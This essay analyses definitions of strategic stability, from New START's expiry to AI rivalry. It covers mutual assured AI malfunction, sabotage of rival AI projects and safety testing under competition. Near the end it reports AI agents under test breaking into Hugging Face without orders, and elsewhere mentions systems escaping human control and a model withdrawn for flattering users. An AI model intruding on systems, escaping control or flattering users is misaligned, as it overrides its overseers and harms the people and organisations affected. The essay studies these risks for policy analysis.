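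Russia's reaction to a smaller shield would also help show why it uses the term as it does. In a May 2026 statement quoted in Reuters' *Russia and China scold the United States over 'Golden Dome' plans*, Russia and China objected to an "unlimited" global system that could destroy missiles before launch. Russia has long defended Moscow with interceptors, and the 1972 treaty allowed each side to defend its capital. If Russian officials objected just as strongly to a small defence of Washington, fear for their ability to retaliate would not explain the objection very well.

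The holistic definition requires judging the whole relationship before reaching any conclusion, so it gives a member of Congress little help in deciding whether to fund the shield.

### Conventional attacks on nuclear forces

Read literally, neither the narrow definition nor the vital-interests definition quite implies that non-nuclear weapons capable of destroying Russian or Chinese nuclear forces are destabilizing. Both definitions seem to support that conclusion, though, and Russian officials agree with it.

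Acton means to include these weapons, but his definition covers only changes of posture that a state makes from fear of an adversary's nuclear first use. If a leader disperses his missiles because conventional cruise missiles are about to hit them, his response falls outside the definition as written. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones destroyed or damaged Russian long-range bombers at their bases. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so on a literal reading, nothing Russia did to protect its bombers from another Ukrainian raid could be a sign of strategic instability.

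In Sartori's terms, Acton extended the concept to new cases but kept a requirement that excludes them. He could fix this by including fear of an attack on a state's nuclear forces or command systems, whatever weapons the attacker uses. The revised definition would cover more cases without becoming vague, because an analyst could still distinguish a missile that can reach a nuclear base from a tank that can't. The remedy would still be to protect the base or limit the missile.

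Colby's definition has a different gap. He wants fear of disarmament to have little or no place in a stable relationship, but a government about to lose its nuclear arsenal to conventional missiles could plausibly say it was defending a vital interest in extreme circumstances. Launching would then satisfy his definition, even though its motive was fear of disarmament. To rule out such a launch, an analyst has to apply first-strike stability as a separate requirement, as Colby intends.

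### The NATO–Russia conventional balance

The definitions differ most over conventional forces that don't threaten nuclear weapons. NATO relied on nuclear threats during the Cold War to offset the Soviet bloc's larger armies, and Russia now relies on them to offset NATO's conventional forces. In *Why is Clinching New START Replacement ‘Absolutely Unlikely Anytime Soon?* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the Russian scholar Dmitry Suslov gives this as Moscow's reason for refusing to limit its shorter-range nuclear weapons.

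Neither imbalance is strategic instability in Acton's sense, though an analyst who uses his definition can still warn about the danger under another name.

Under Colby's definition, the balance matters because it affects how soon a government runs out of alternatives to using nuclear weapons. Colby wrote in 2013 that Russia met his standard by threatening first use only if the survival of the state was in jeopardy. An American who adopts his definition therefore has to accept some Russian nuclear threats against NATO as legitimate.

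This counts in the definition's favour, because people who use a definition that never leads them to a conclusion they dislike may only be labelling their own side's interests. Acton's definition can also lead to unwelcome conclusions. An American who adopts it has to call hidden Russian missile submarines stabilising, even though they would make a war harder to win. Russian officials rarely, if ever, describe an American deployment as stabilising or one of their own as destabilising, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would count against their judgments.

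Russian officials are nevertheless right that the conventional balance affects the risk of war, and Walton and Gray would agree. But governments can negotiate about it without calling it strategic stability. Russia, the United States and Ukraine met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026 to discuss ending the war in Ukraine. Sputnik's *No Understanding on New Round of Trilateral Ukraine Talks* (2026) reports that the head of the Russian delegation called Europe's security architecture the central topic.

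### What followed the end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that Putin had offered to respect the limits for another year if Washington did the same. Trump ignored the offer and said he wanted a new treaty to include China, which refused. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

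The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said both governments saw a need to start talks as soon as possible. Six months later the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that there was still no dialogue. On 1 October Putin again said Russia was ready for talks, but later that month the newspaper Vedomosti reported that Deputy Foreign Minister Ryabkov saw no conditions for a bilateral dialogue on strategic stability. In November Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. After the meeting, according to Kommersant, Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either between Russia and the United States or among all three countries.

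Under the narrow definition, the end of the limits matters if it leads either side to deploy weapons that make a first strike more tempting. Suppose a country keeps 400 missiles in silos, with one warhead on each. An attacker who aims two warheads at each silo uses 800 to destroy 400. If the country puts three warheads on each missile, the same 800 can destroy 1,200. New START discouraged this because 1,200 warheads in silos would have left only 350 for submarines and bombers. With no limit, a country can put more warheads in its silos without taking any from its submarines and bombers.

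The treaty had also let each side check what the other was deploying, but most of that information was lost before the treaty's limits expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped exchanging the required data. An analyst concerned about fear of a first strike might reasonably prioritize restoring data exchanges, even if new limits proved impossible.

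Equal ceilings matter less under Colby's definition, because he considers parity irrelevant apart from its effect on perceptions. By that standard, the United States could add warheads because of China without necessarily destabilising its relationship with Russia. But Russian officials care about parity, so its effect on perceptions could be large.

The politics of the treaty's end fit the holistic view well. Suslov argues that US-Russian relations had improved under Trump, but not enough for serious negotiations. In his account, Washington did not want to widen its agenda with Moscow before settling the war in Ukraine, and Trump had domestic reasons not to rescue a treaty that Obama had signed and Biden had extended. Even his explanation isn't purely political, because he also mentions an American belief that the limits were harmful when the United States faced two major nuclear rivals,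 which is a military reason. He predicted that neither country would add many deployed warheads soon.

Russia and China blamed American irresponsibility for the treaty's end. Putin's offer to extend its limits did not depend on first settling disputes over NATO's conventional superiority or enlargement, but Russia insisted that talks on a new agreement cover everything that affects strategic stability.

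### What the narrow definition leaves out

As Ford's example of Ukraine showed, two states can meet the narrow definition during a major war. Many readers would find a report of "strategic stability" at such a time reassuring. An analyst who uses the narrow definition should therefore also report the risk of war, particularly to people who don't know the definition.

Payne and Dodge anticipated part of this problem in July 2021, seven months before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They argued that Moscow seemed to regard threats of limited nuclear first use as a way to advance expansionist goals. They concluded that nobody can call a weapon stabilising on technical grounds alone, because the same missile could protect an existing border or help to destroy it.

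A weapon's purpose affects the risk of war, but it is a poor basis for classing weapons as stabilising or destabilising, because governments nearly always describe their own purposes as defensive. The United States and Russia could each call its own missiles stabilising and the other's destabilising, and a definition based on purpose would not help them settle the dispute. Payne and Dodge partly avoid this problem by pointing to Russia's conduct in Ukraine and Georgia. An analyst can do the same, but should report a government's aims separately from the vulnerability of its forces, because the two need different remedies.

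A broad agenda also has a practical advantage, because a weaker party may refuse to discuss the one subject the stronger party cares about unless it can raise its own concerns. Invented figures show how adding a subject can make agreement possible or impossible.

| Proposed commitment | Value to the United States | Value to Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons | +3 | −1 |
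| Limits on American missile defences | −1 | +3 |
| A permanent ban on NATO enlargement | −10 | +4 |

Russia would refuse the limits on shorter-range weapons by themselves, and the United States would refuse the limits on missile defences by themselves. If the two governments combine these commitments, each gains 2 and they can agree. If they add the ban on NATO enlargement, the package is worth +6 to Russia but −8 to the United States, so the United States rejects it.

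The superpowers reached a bargain of the first kind in May 1972, when they signed one agreement limiting missile defences and another limiting offensive missiles. Soviet negotiators had wanted to limit defences alone, and this time it was the Nixon administration that insisted on the broader agenda.

An analyst has to consider each row of the table separately to judge the value of each commitment, though a negotiator may have to combine them to get an agreement. Calling the whole package "strategic stability" could help start the talks, but it would be a mistake to infer from the label that every commitment in the package reduces the fear of a first strike.

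### The dialogue of 2021

Biden and Putin announced a "strategic stability dialogue" in June 2021 to prepare for future arms control, but they did not define strategic stability. Before the first session, Payne and Dodge argued that the United States should agree at home on what the term meant. Otherwise, they wrote, Washington would have little basis except "transient political fashion" for judging either side's forces and proposals. They also thought the phrase suggested defensive intentions to Western audiences, so Russia could benefit from using it whatever its real aims were.

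The delegations met in Geneva in July and September. At the September meeting they created two working groups, one on principles and objectives for future arms control and one on "capabilities and actions with strategic effects". The second group's title was broad enough for each side to raise its own complaints.

In December 2021 Russia published draft agreements that would have stopped NATO from admitting new members and required it to withdraw forces from Eastern Europe. Another session of the dialogue in January dealt largely with these demands. American officials refused to close NATO to new members, but offered to discuss missile deployments in Europe and limits on military exercises. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and the United States suspended the dialogue.

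A precise definition very probably would not have prevented the invasion. The vague title may even have helped, because the two governments could meet before agreeing on what belonged on the agenda. If they had needed a shared definition first, they would have had to decide whether NATO's enlargement was a matter of strategic stability before they could discuss missiles.

Payne and Dodge's advice to settle the meaning at home is sound for a different reason. A delegation needs to know which of the other side's demands would make nuclear forces safer, which would reduce the risk of conventional war, and which would mainly give the other government more influence. In January 2022 the American officials seem to have made such distinctions without an agreed definition of strategic stability, agreeing to discuss some subjects and refusing others.

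A narrower name for the talks would not have settled their agenda either. The Shenzhen declaration of November 2026 refers to nuclear risks rather than strategic stability, but Ryabkov said, according to the Russian news agency Interfax, that nuclear risks cannot be considered apart from "all factors" affecting strategic stability, and that it would be rash to reduce security to the nuclear factor. If talks begin, American negotiators will still have to decide which of those factors they are willing to discuss.

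## What a definition of AI stability would have to specify

AI has revived the argument over what belongs under strategic stability, often before anyone has defined the term. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects five papers on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the papers without asking the contributors to agree on what "stability" meant. The editors say the word generally refers to conflict between states, but add that AGI could also upset economies and institutions.

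### Four conditions that writers call stability

Some writers use "stability" in its old nuclear sense and ask whether AI will make a first strike more tempting, for instance by finding mobile missiles or disabling command systems. James Fearon doubts that AGI could make a disarming strike reliable, because the attacker could never test the whole operation in advance and the defender could use decoys, move weapons at random, cut its computers off from outside networks and deliver its warheads in other ways. But he concedes in a footnote that AI might improve missile defence or targeting enough to cause more arms racing and dangerous changes in how states control their weapons. Acton would count those changes as instability if they came from fear of a first strike, even if no such strike could succeed.

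Miles Brundage, another contributor, worries about a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other before leaders understand what is happening. False alarms are an old danger, but automation leaves less time to check them. He mentions early steps towards keeping the use of force under human judgment, including Biden and Xi's agreement in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons.

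A second group of writers focuses on attacks on AI projects themselves. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect a state to sabotage a rival that seems about to gain sole possession of it, with methods ranging from covert interference with training to physical attacks on data centres. They call this stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In a stable rivalry of this kind, no state tries for a monopoly because each expects sabotage in response.

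Brundage thinks the speed of competition is itself dangerous, because companies and governments that fear losing will cut corners on safety. Sarah Kreps thinks the greater danger is a long period in which governments can't tell how far their rivals have got, so faster competition that everyone can monitor might be safer.

The broadest usage covers international relations as a whole. OpenAI writes of AI disrupting "the foundations of international stability" through its effects on scientific discovery, planning and other functions of government. *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes a project that covers biological weapons, nuclear stability, the financial sector, loss of control over AI systems, and competition between the United States and China. Xi's phrase "constructive strategic stability" is similarly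 broad.

A government has to know which of these conditions it is trying to protect before it can judge whether a new data centre or a testing rule is destabilising. The title of a research programme can reasonably be looser.

### Acton's template with AI in it

Acton's definition of strategic stability can be adapted to other rivalries. In its general form, a rivalry is stable if no party has or perceives an incentive to do X out of fear that another will do Y first. Neither Acton nor the writers on AI have proposed the three AI versions below.

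| Version | X, what a frightened party does | Y, what it fears the other will do first |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear (Acton) | Fires, moves or adds nuclear weapons | Use nuclear weapons |
| Reciprocal sabotage | Attacks the other's AI project | Attack its own AI project |
| Preventive sabotage | Attacks the other's AI project | Gain a decisive advantage from AI |
| Hasty deployment | Deploys a system before finishing the tests it thinks necessary | Deploy a rival system |

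Reciprocal sabotage most closely resembles the nuclear case, but the reason to strike first is weaker. A nuclear first strike protects the attacker by destroying weapons that might otherwise be used against it. If China wrecked an American data centre, the American hackers and missiles that threatened Chinese data centres would mostly remain. Fear of sabotage therefore gives China a good reason to guard its own projects but little reason to attack first. The main exception would be an AI system that was doing the hacking, because destroying it would stop its attacks.

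Most of the debate about MAIM concerns preventive sabotage. In his chapter on attacks in Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller distinguishes a pre-emptive strike, which forestalls an expected attack, from a preventive one, in which a state fights now because it expects to be worse off later. Acton's definition covers pre-emption. Prevention is closer to the case Jervis added, in which a government strikes because it expects continued peace to do it great harm.

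A definition of AI stability that ignored prevention would omit the danger that started the discussion. But once the definition includes fear of being overtaken, it may cover almost any rising power, with or without AI. To stay narrow, it has to state which advantages count as decisive. Mueller lists four that enthusiasts for AGI have predicted:

- offensive military and cyber power that other states can't defend against
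- defences that would stop even a large nuclear attack
- explosive economic growth
- tools that could manipulate a rival's political system

A strict definition could count only the first two, insofar as they would remove another state's ability to retaliate. Rapid growth also frightens rivals, but they have lived with that fear for centuries and would probably have years to respond. The case for leaving out political manipulation is weaker, because a government under an enemy's control might never order retaliation. Fearon considers such complete control fanciful and expects more distrust and division instead.

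### When sabotage looks worthwhile

A rival has probability q of gaining a decisive advantage if nobody interferes, which would do damage D. An attack removes a share s of that probability and exposes the attacker to expected harm C, mostly from retaliation. Attacking then looks better than waiting if q is greater than C ÷ (s × D). The figures below are invented. The attacker suffers harm of 30 if the victim knows who did it, and the victim has one chance in four of tracing covert sabotage.

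| Attack | Share of the danger removed (s) | Damage feared (D) | Expected cost (C) | Attack looks better when q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open attack on an exposed project | 50% | 100 | 30 | 60% |
| Open attack on a protected, dispersed project | 20% | 100 | 30 | Never |
| Covert sabotage of an exposed project | 20% | 100 | 7.5 | 38% |
| The same sabotage, with less to fear from the rival | 20% | 30 | 7.5 | Never |

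Of Mueller's three ways to discourage an attack, protection reduces s, the threat of punishment raises C, and reassurance lowers D or q. He regards better attribution as plainly desirable, and the table supports this view, since the good chance of escaping punishment is the main reason covert sabotage has a low threshold. He also observes that attacks small enough to hide may achieve less, which is why covert sabotage removes only 20 per cent of the danger here.

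Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat of such attacks would keep both sides from trying for dominance. Mazarr doubts this in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He writes that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state might also expect to reach superintelligence before anyone stopped it, and then to be able to prevent the attack.

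Mazarr had already criticised MAIM in an earlier essay with Mueller and Iskander Rehman. In AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to the charge that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". They say the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that a rival who sabotages it is defending itself. Acton's template has the advantage that it can be applied without first settling that dispute. A fearful government can have an incentive to attack even if the attack would be unjustified, and its rival needs to know about that incentive.

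RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* uses game theory to model the same rivalry. In the simplest version, the United States and China would both enjoy the most economic growth if they cooperated, but each does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each, a lone saboteur gets 4 and its victim 0, and mutual sabotage is worth 1 to each. Both then choose sabotage and end up with 1.

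*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that MAIM never reaches an equilibrium. The simplest RAND model suggests a different problem, because its equilibrium is sabotage rather than restraint.

Later versions of the RAND model include repeated play, which can make restraint rational. In the invented example, a state that breaks the truce gains 1 at once but loses 2 in every later round. If the rivalry has an 80 per cent chance of continuing after each round, the state can expect to lose 8 over four more rounds, so it should hold back. If instead each round has an 80 per cent chance of being the last because somebody wins outright, the expected loss is only 0.5, and sabotage leaves the state better off. A belief that superintelligence will soon decide the contest can therefore undermine cooperation even between governments that have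 kept their agreements for years.

### Data centres as cities or as missiles

Mazarr's most fundamental objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. He argues that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike, whereas MAIM requires both sides to keep that ability. Hendrycks and his co-authors want data centres to remain vulnerable to attack.

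Whether this inverts the old logic depends on what a data centre resembles. Schelling wanted weapons to be safe and cities exposed. If a data centre is like a city, something valuable that an enemy can hold hostage, then MAIM follows his scheme. Destroying it hurts the owner but doesn't make the attacker safer, so nobody gains by striking first. But if a data centre is more like a missile in an unprotected silo, destroying it early removes a threat, so the attacker has a reason to hurry. Mazarr has the stronger argument if we accept his opponents' premise that the finished system will give its owner military dominance.

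Protecting data centres isn't necessarily safe. Submarines with inaccurate missiles can punish an attacker but can't disarm him, whereas an AI project that nobody can sabotage might eventually do both. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of ballistic missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable. In the calculation above, a protected project was never worth attacking when the feared damage was 100, but if the damage rises to 400, an open attack looks better once q exceeds 38 per cent.

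*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) nevertheless recommends resilience. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter new military capabilities that a rival might gain from AI. These countermeasures answer some of the objection because they reduce what each side stands to lose by coming second. Mazarr similarly proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and that both invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind.

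Existing nuclear second-strike forces may be the closest equivalent to a second-strike capability in AI. Fearon argues that even a state with a great economic and military lead from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival whose forces were properly arranged. Leaders who believe him have less to fear from coming second and less reason to sabotage whoever is ahead, unless they also believe that AI will soon find their submarines or stop their missiles. Stability between AI projects therefore depends partly on stability between nuclear forces, although nuclear weapons offer much less protection against economic decline or political manipulation.

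### What rivals can observe

A government must know roughly how far its rival has progressed before it can apply either sabotage-based version of the definition. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on this knowledge and that its proponents underestimate how hard it is to get. Mazarr thinks the difficulty goes beyond spying, because he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small, uneven steps. There may therefore be no moment when everyone can see that a rival has reached it. He and his RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other obsessively.

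Brundage points out that the most capable AI systems need specialised chips, large buildings and a lot of electricity, all of which outsiders can partly track. But even knowing exactly where all the chips were would leave gaps, because a company can rent computing power in another country, the same chips can do many different jobs, and a better training method can get more out of the same hardware.

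Kreps and Brundage both recommend more transparency, which would reduce mistaken fears but could also confirm correct ones. Suppose a rival is close to a decisive advantage in 5 per cent of intelligence assessments, and analysts raise the alarm in 80 per cent of those cases. They also raise some false alarms. A government that follows the earlier calculation uses covert sabotage only if an alarm is more than 38 per cent likely to be right.

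| False alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is right | Covert sabotage looks worthwhile | Mistaken attacks per 1,000 assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | No | 0 |
| 5% | 46% | Yes | About 48 |
| 1% | 81% | Yes | About 10 |

In this example, moderately good intelligence is the most dangerous. A government with poor intelligence doesn't trust its alarms enough to act on them, and one with very good intelligence makes fewer mistakes. Brundage expects an intermediate degree of transparency by default. The pattern depends on the invented figures and on the government calculating calmly. A frightened government might act on poor intelligence too. Still, the example is a reason not to assume that each increase in transparency will make things safer.

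RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes six runs of an exercise in which participants play senior American officials. US intelligence agencies tell them that China's leaders have decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. The players therefore know China's aim, budget and deadline from the start, whereas a real president might have to guess them.

Kreps also hopes that AGI could reduce misunderstanding by forecasting how a rival would interpret a blockade or a new weapon. Rivals might use separate systems with shared rules for testing them, so neither would have to disclose its secrets. She acknowledges that leaders could trust faulty forecasts too much. Mueller is more sceptical, because decisions to go to war have many causes and historians have few cases for a machine to learn from.

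Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so similar that inspectors would have to see many commercial and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a kind of cartel and agree to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for instance by requiring separate hardware. That might help with a drone or a targeting system. It would do much less to discourage preventive sabotage, because a rival would fear a powerful general-purpose system even if its owner had so far used it only to design medicines.

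### Haste, and whose fear counts

Governments are the main parties in the sabotage versions, where companies are mostly targets, but companies are parties to hasty deployment because they decide when to release most new systems. Brundage reports that the 2025 safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed the companies to relax their safeguards if competitors did so. This is unusually direct evidence of the kind Acton's template requires, because the companies said in advance that they might do X if others did Y.

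Brundage's evidence from the companies' conduct is less conclusive. Outside testers sometimes used to have many months to examine a model before release, but by 2025 they typically had days or weeks. Brundage accepts that better procedures explain some of this reduction. He argues that if they explained all of it, companies would be fixing more known or easily discovered faults before release, but OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. One withdrawn model is weak evidence of a trend, and companies may also have had more faults to find as their systems became more complicated.

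Even when there is good evidence that developers are rushing, the right remedy depends on why they are doing it. The table below uses invented figures to show what a developer gains, after allowing for the risk of an accident.

| | Other developer finishes testing | Other developer releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Finish testing | 10 | 2 |
| Release early | 8 | 5 |

This developer prefers to finish testing if the other does too. It releases early only if it thinks the other is more than 40 per cent likely to do so, so its haste is a case of Schelling's reciprocal fear. Reliable evidence that the other is still testing would keep it from releasing early. But if releasing early while the other waits were worth 12 instead of 8, the developer would do so however much it trusted its competitor. Its motive would then be profit rather than fear, so its haste would fall outside the adapted definition.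 Verification would not help without a penalty or a reward. Brundage recommends combining common standards, verification and incentives, which seems right if nobody knows which kind of company they are dealing with.

The dispute between Brundage and Kreps over speed also depends on their timetables. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so acceleration could remove many years of uncertainty. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is roughly right, the uncertain period will be short anyway, and hurrying will achieve much less.

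Companies also affect the sabotage versions. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control an AGI built by a private American laboratory. They would then have less reason to fear American dominance, though perhaps more reason to fear the laboratory. He also points out that companies have strong incentives to exaggerate what AGI will do, because this attracts investment. A rival government might take these claims seriously and raise its estimate of q. Only governments are likely to bomb a data centre, but a definition that recognised only governments as parties would miss this source of fear.

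### Harm that no government ordered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No government had ordered the intrusion. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part.

An attack that no one ordered doesn't fit any of the adapted versions, because no party carries it out from fear of a rival. It could still lead to instability if the victim's government blamed another state and retaliated, or attacked that state's AI projects in the belief that worse was coming. RAND examined a similar problem in four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants had to advise the president after a massive cyberattack that the US government was struggling to attribute. Under a narrow definition, an unordered attack would be an accident or a crime, and only the response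 to it could count as instability between states.

This leaves out much of what worries these writers. Fearon thinks AGI will endanger national security more by helping individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction than by causing war between great powers. Mazarr expects a long series of separate harms, some caused by criminals and terrorists, some by systems that escape human control, and few by the other great power. If they are right, the United States and China could achieve stability in all the adapted senses while the danger to their citizens grew.

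An analyst can report such dangers under their own names, as with the conventional balance. Keeping them separate matters because the remedies can conflict. Better security at an AI laboratory makes it harder for a terrorist to steal a model, but it may also make it harder for a rival state to sabotage the project. Mazarr lists preventing the uncontrolled spread of AI as another part of Hendrycks and his co-authors' strategy, so they want laboratories to be secure against theft but vulnerable to sabotage. These aims are partly compatible, since a company could guard the files that contain its model while leaving its power supply exposed. Brundage thinks the United States and China might agree on strong security for both sides' most capable projects, which would help against thieves but leave much less room for MAIM.

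### The case for breadth

Gavin makes the best historical argument for a wider view. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, he applies to AI his view that a political settlement had to come first in the Cold War, and suggests that what states want to do with a new technology may matter more than which technology they have. He also wants analysts to consider stability between the great powers and as technology spreads to other states and groups, and thinks China and the United States may share an interest in controlling both.

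Politics can change the sabotage calculation, because D, the damage a government fears from a rival's success, depends heavily on what it thinks the rival would do with its advantage. Mueller remarks that if Beijing welcomed the prospect of American leadership in AI, that would solve the problem of Chinese preventive attacks. He doesn't expect this soon, but he finds it odd that people who predict enormous technological change so often assume that hostility between Washington and Beijing will stay unchanged.

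Leaders' beliefs about the race are also political facts, and an analyst can't infer them from a list of data centres. According to Mazarr, American officials think they are ahead and can stay there, while most Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Mueller adds that China might be content to follow closely and exploit American breakthroughs. A government with that strategy would prefer spying to sabotage, since it would want the American project to succeed. These beliefs would make a preventive attack unlikely for now, even if every data centre were vulnerable.

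This evidence supports including political aims in the analysis, much as Jervis wanted for nuclear crises. It gives less support to defining AI stability as good relations. Mazarr himself says that perceptions could change if one side came to expect a sudden strategic defeat, and protection already in place would then be very valuable. Technical protection also takes longer than political reassurance. A president can change the tone of relations at a summit, but engineers need years to disperse data centres or develop a reliable way to trace sabotage.

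### The US–China dialogue on AI

Trump and Xi created a forum for some of these issues in September 2026. After their summit, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). According to the American account, both sides agreed to the term "super intelligence". Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but a Chinese statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

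The two names suggest different agendas. A dialogue about superintelligence might concentrate on the most powerful future systems, and therefore on decisive advantage and loss of control. A dialogue about AI could cover almost anything, from military drones to trade in chips. Neither government appears to have defined stability for the dialogue. The next exchange was due by November. The Shenzhen declaration, issued that month, promised a separate dialogue on nuclear risks.

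A channel for discussing incidents can be useful without a definition of AI stability. If AI agents attacked a Chinese bank, an American official could use the channel to say that nobody in Washington had ordered the attack. China would still need a reason to believe him, so attribution matters even when the two governments are talking. The channel might also help with a false alarm about a military system, if there were enough time for a call.

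Limits on AI development would be harder to discuss without deciding what each side is supposed to fear, as American export controls on advanced chips show. Under the reciprocal version, in which each side fears an attack on its own projects, the controls are a trade issue and Chinese complaints about them are irrelevant to stability. Under the preventive version, the controls could be destabilising if Chinese leaders believed they would leave China permanently behind, since those leaders would then have more reason to sabotage American projects. Washington could answer that the controls also slow a rival whose success it fears, and so reduce its own incentive to attack. Both claims could be true, so American negotiators would have to judge which effect was larger to know whether the controls made the rivalry more stable.
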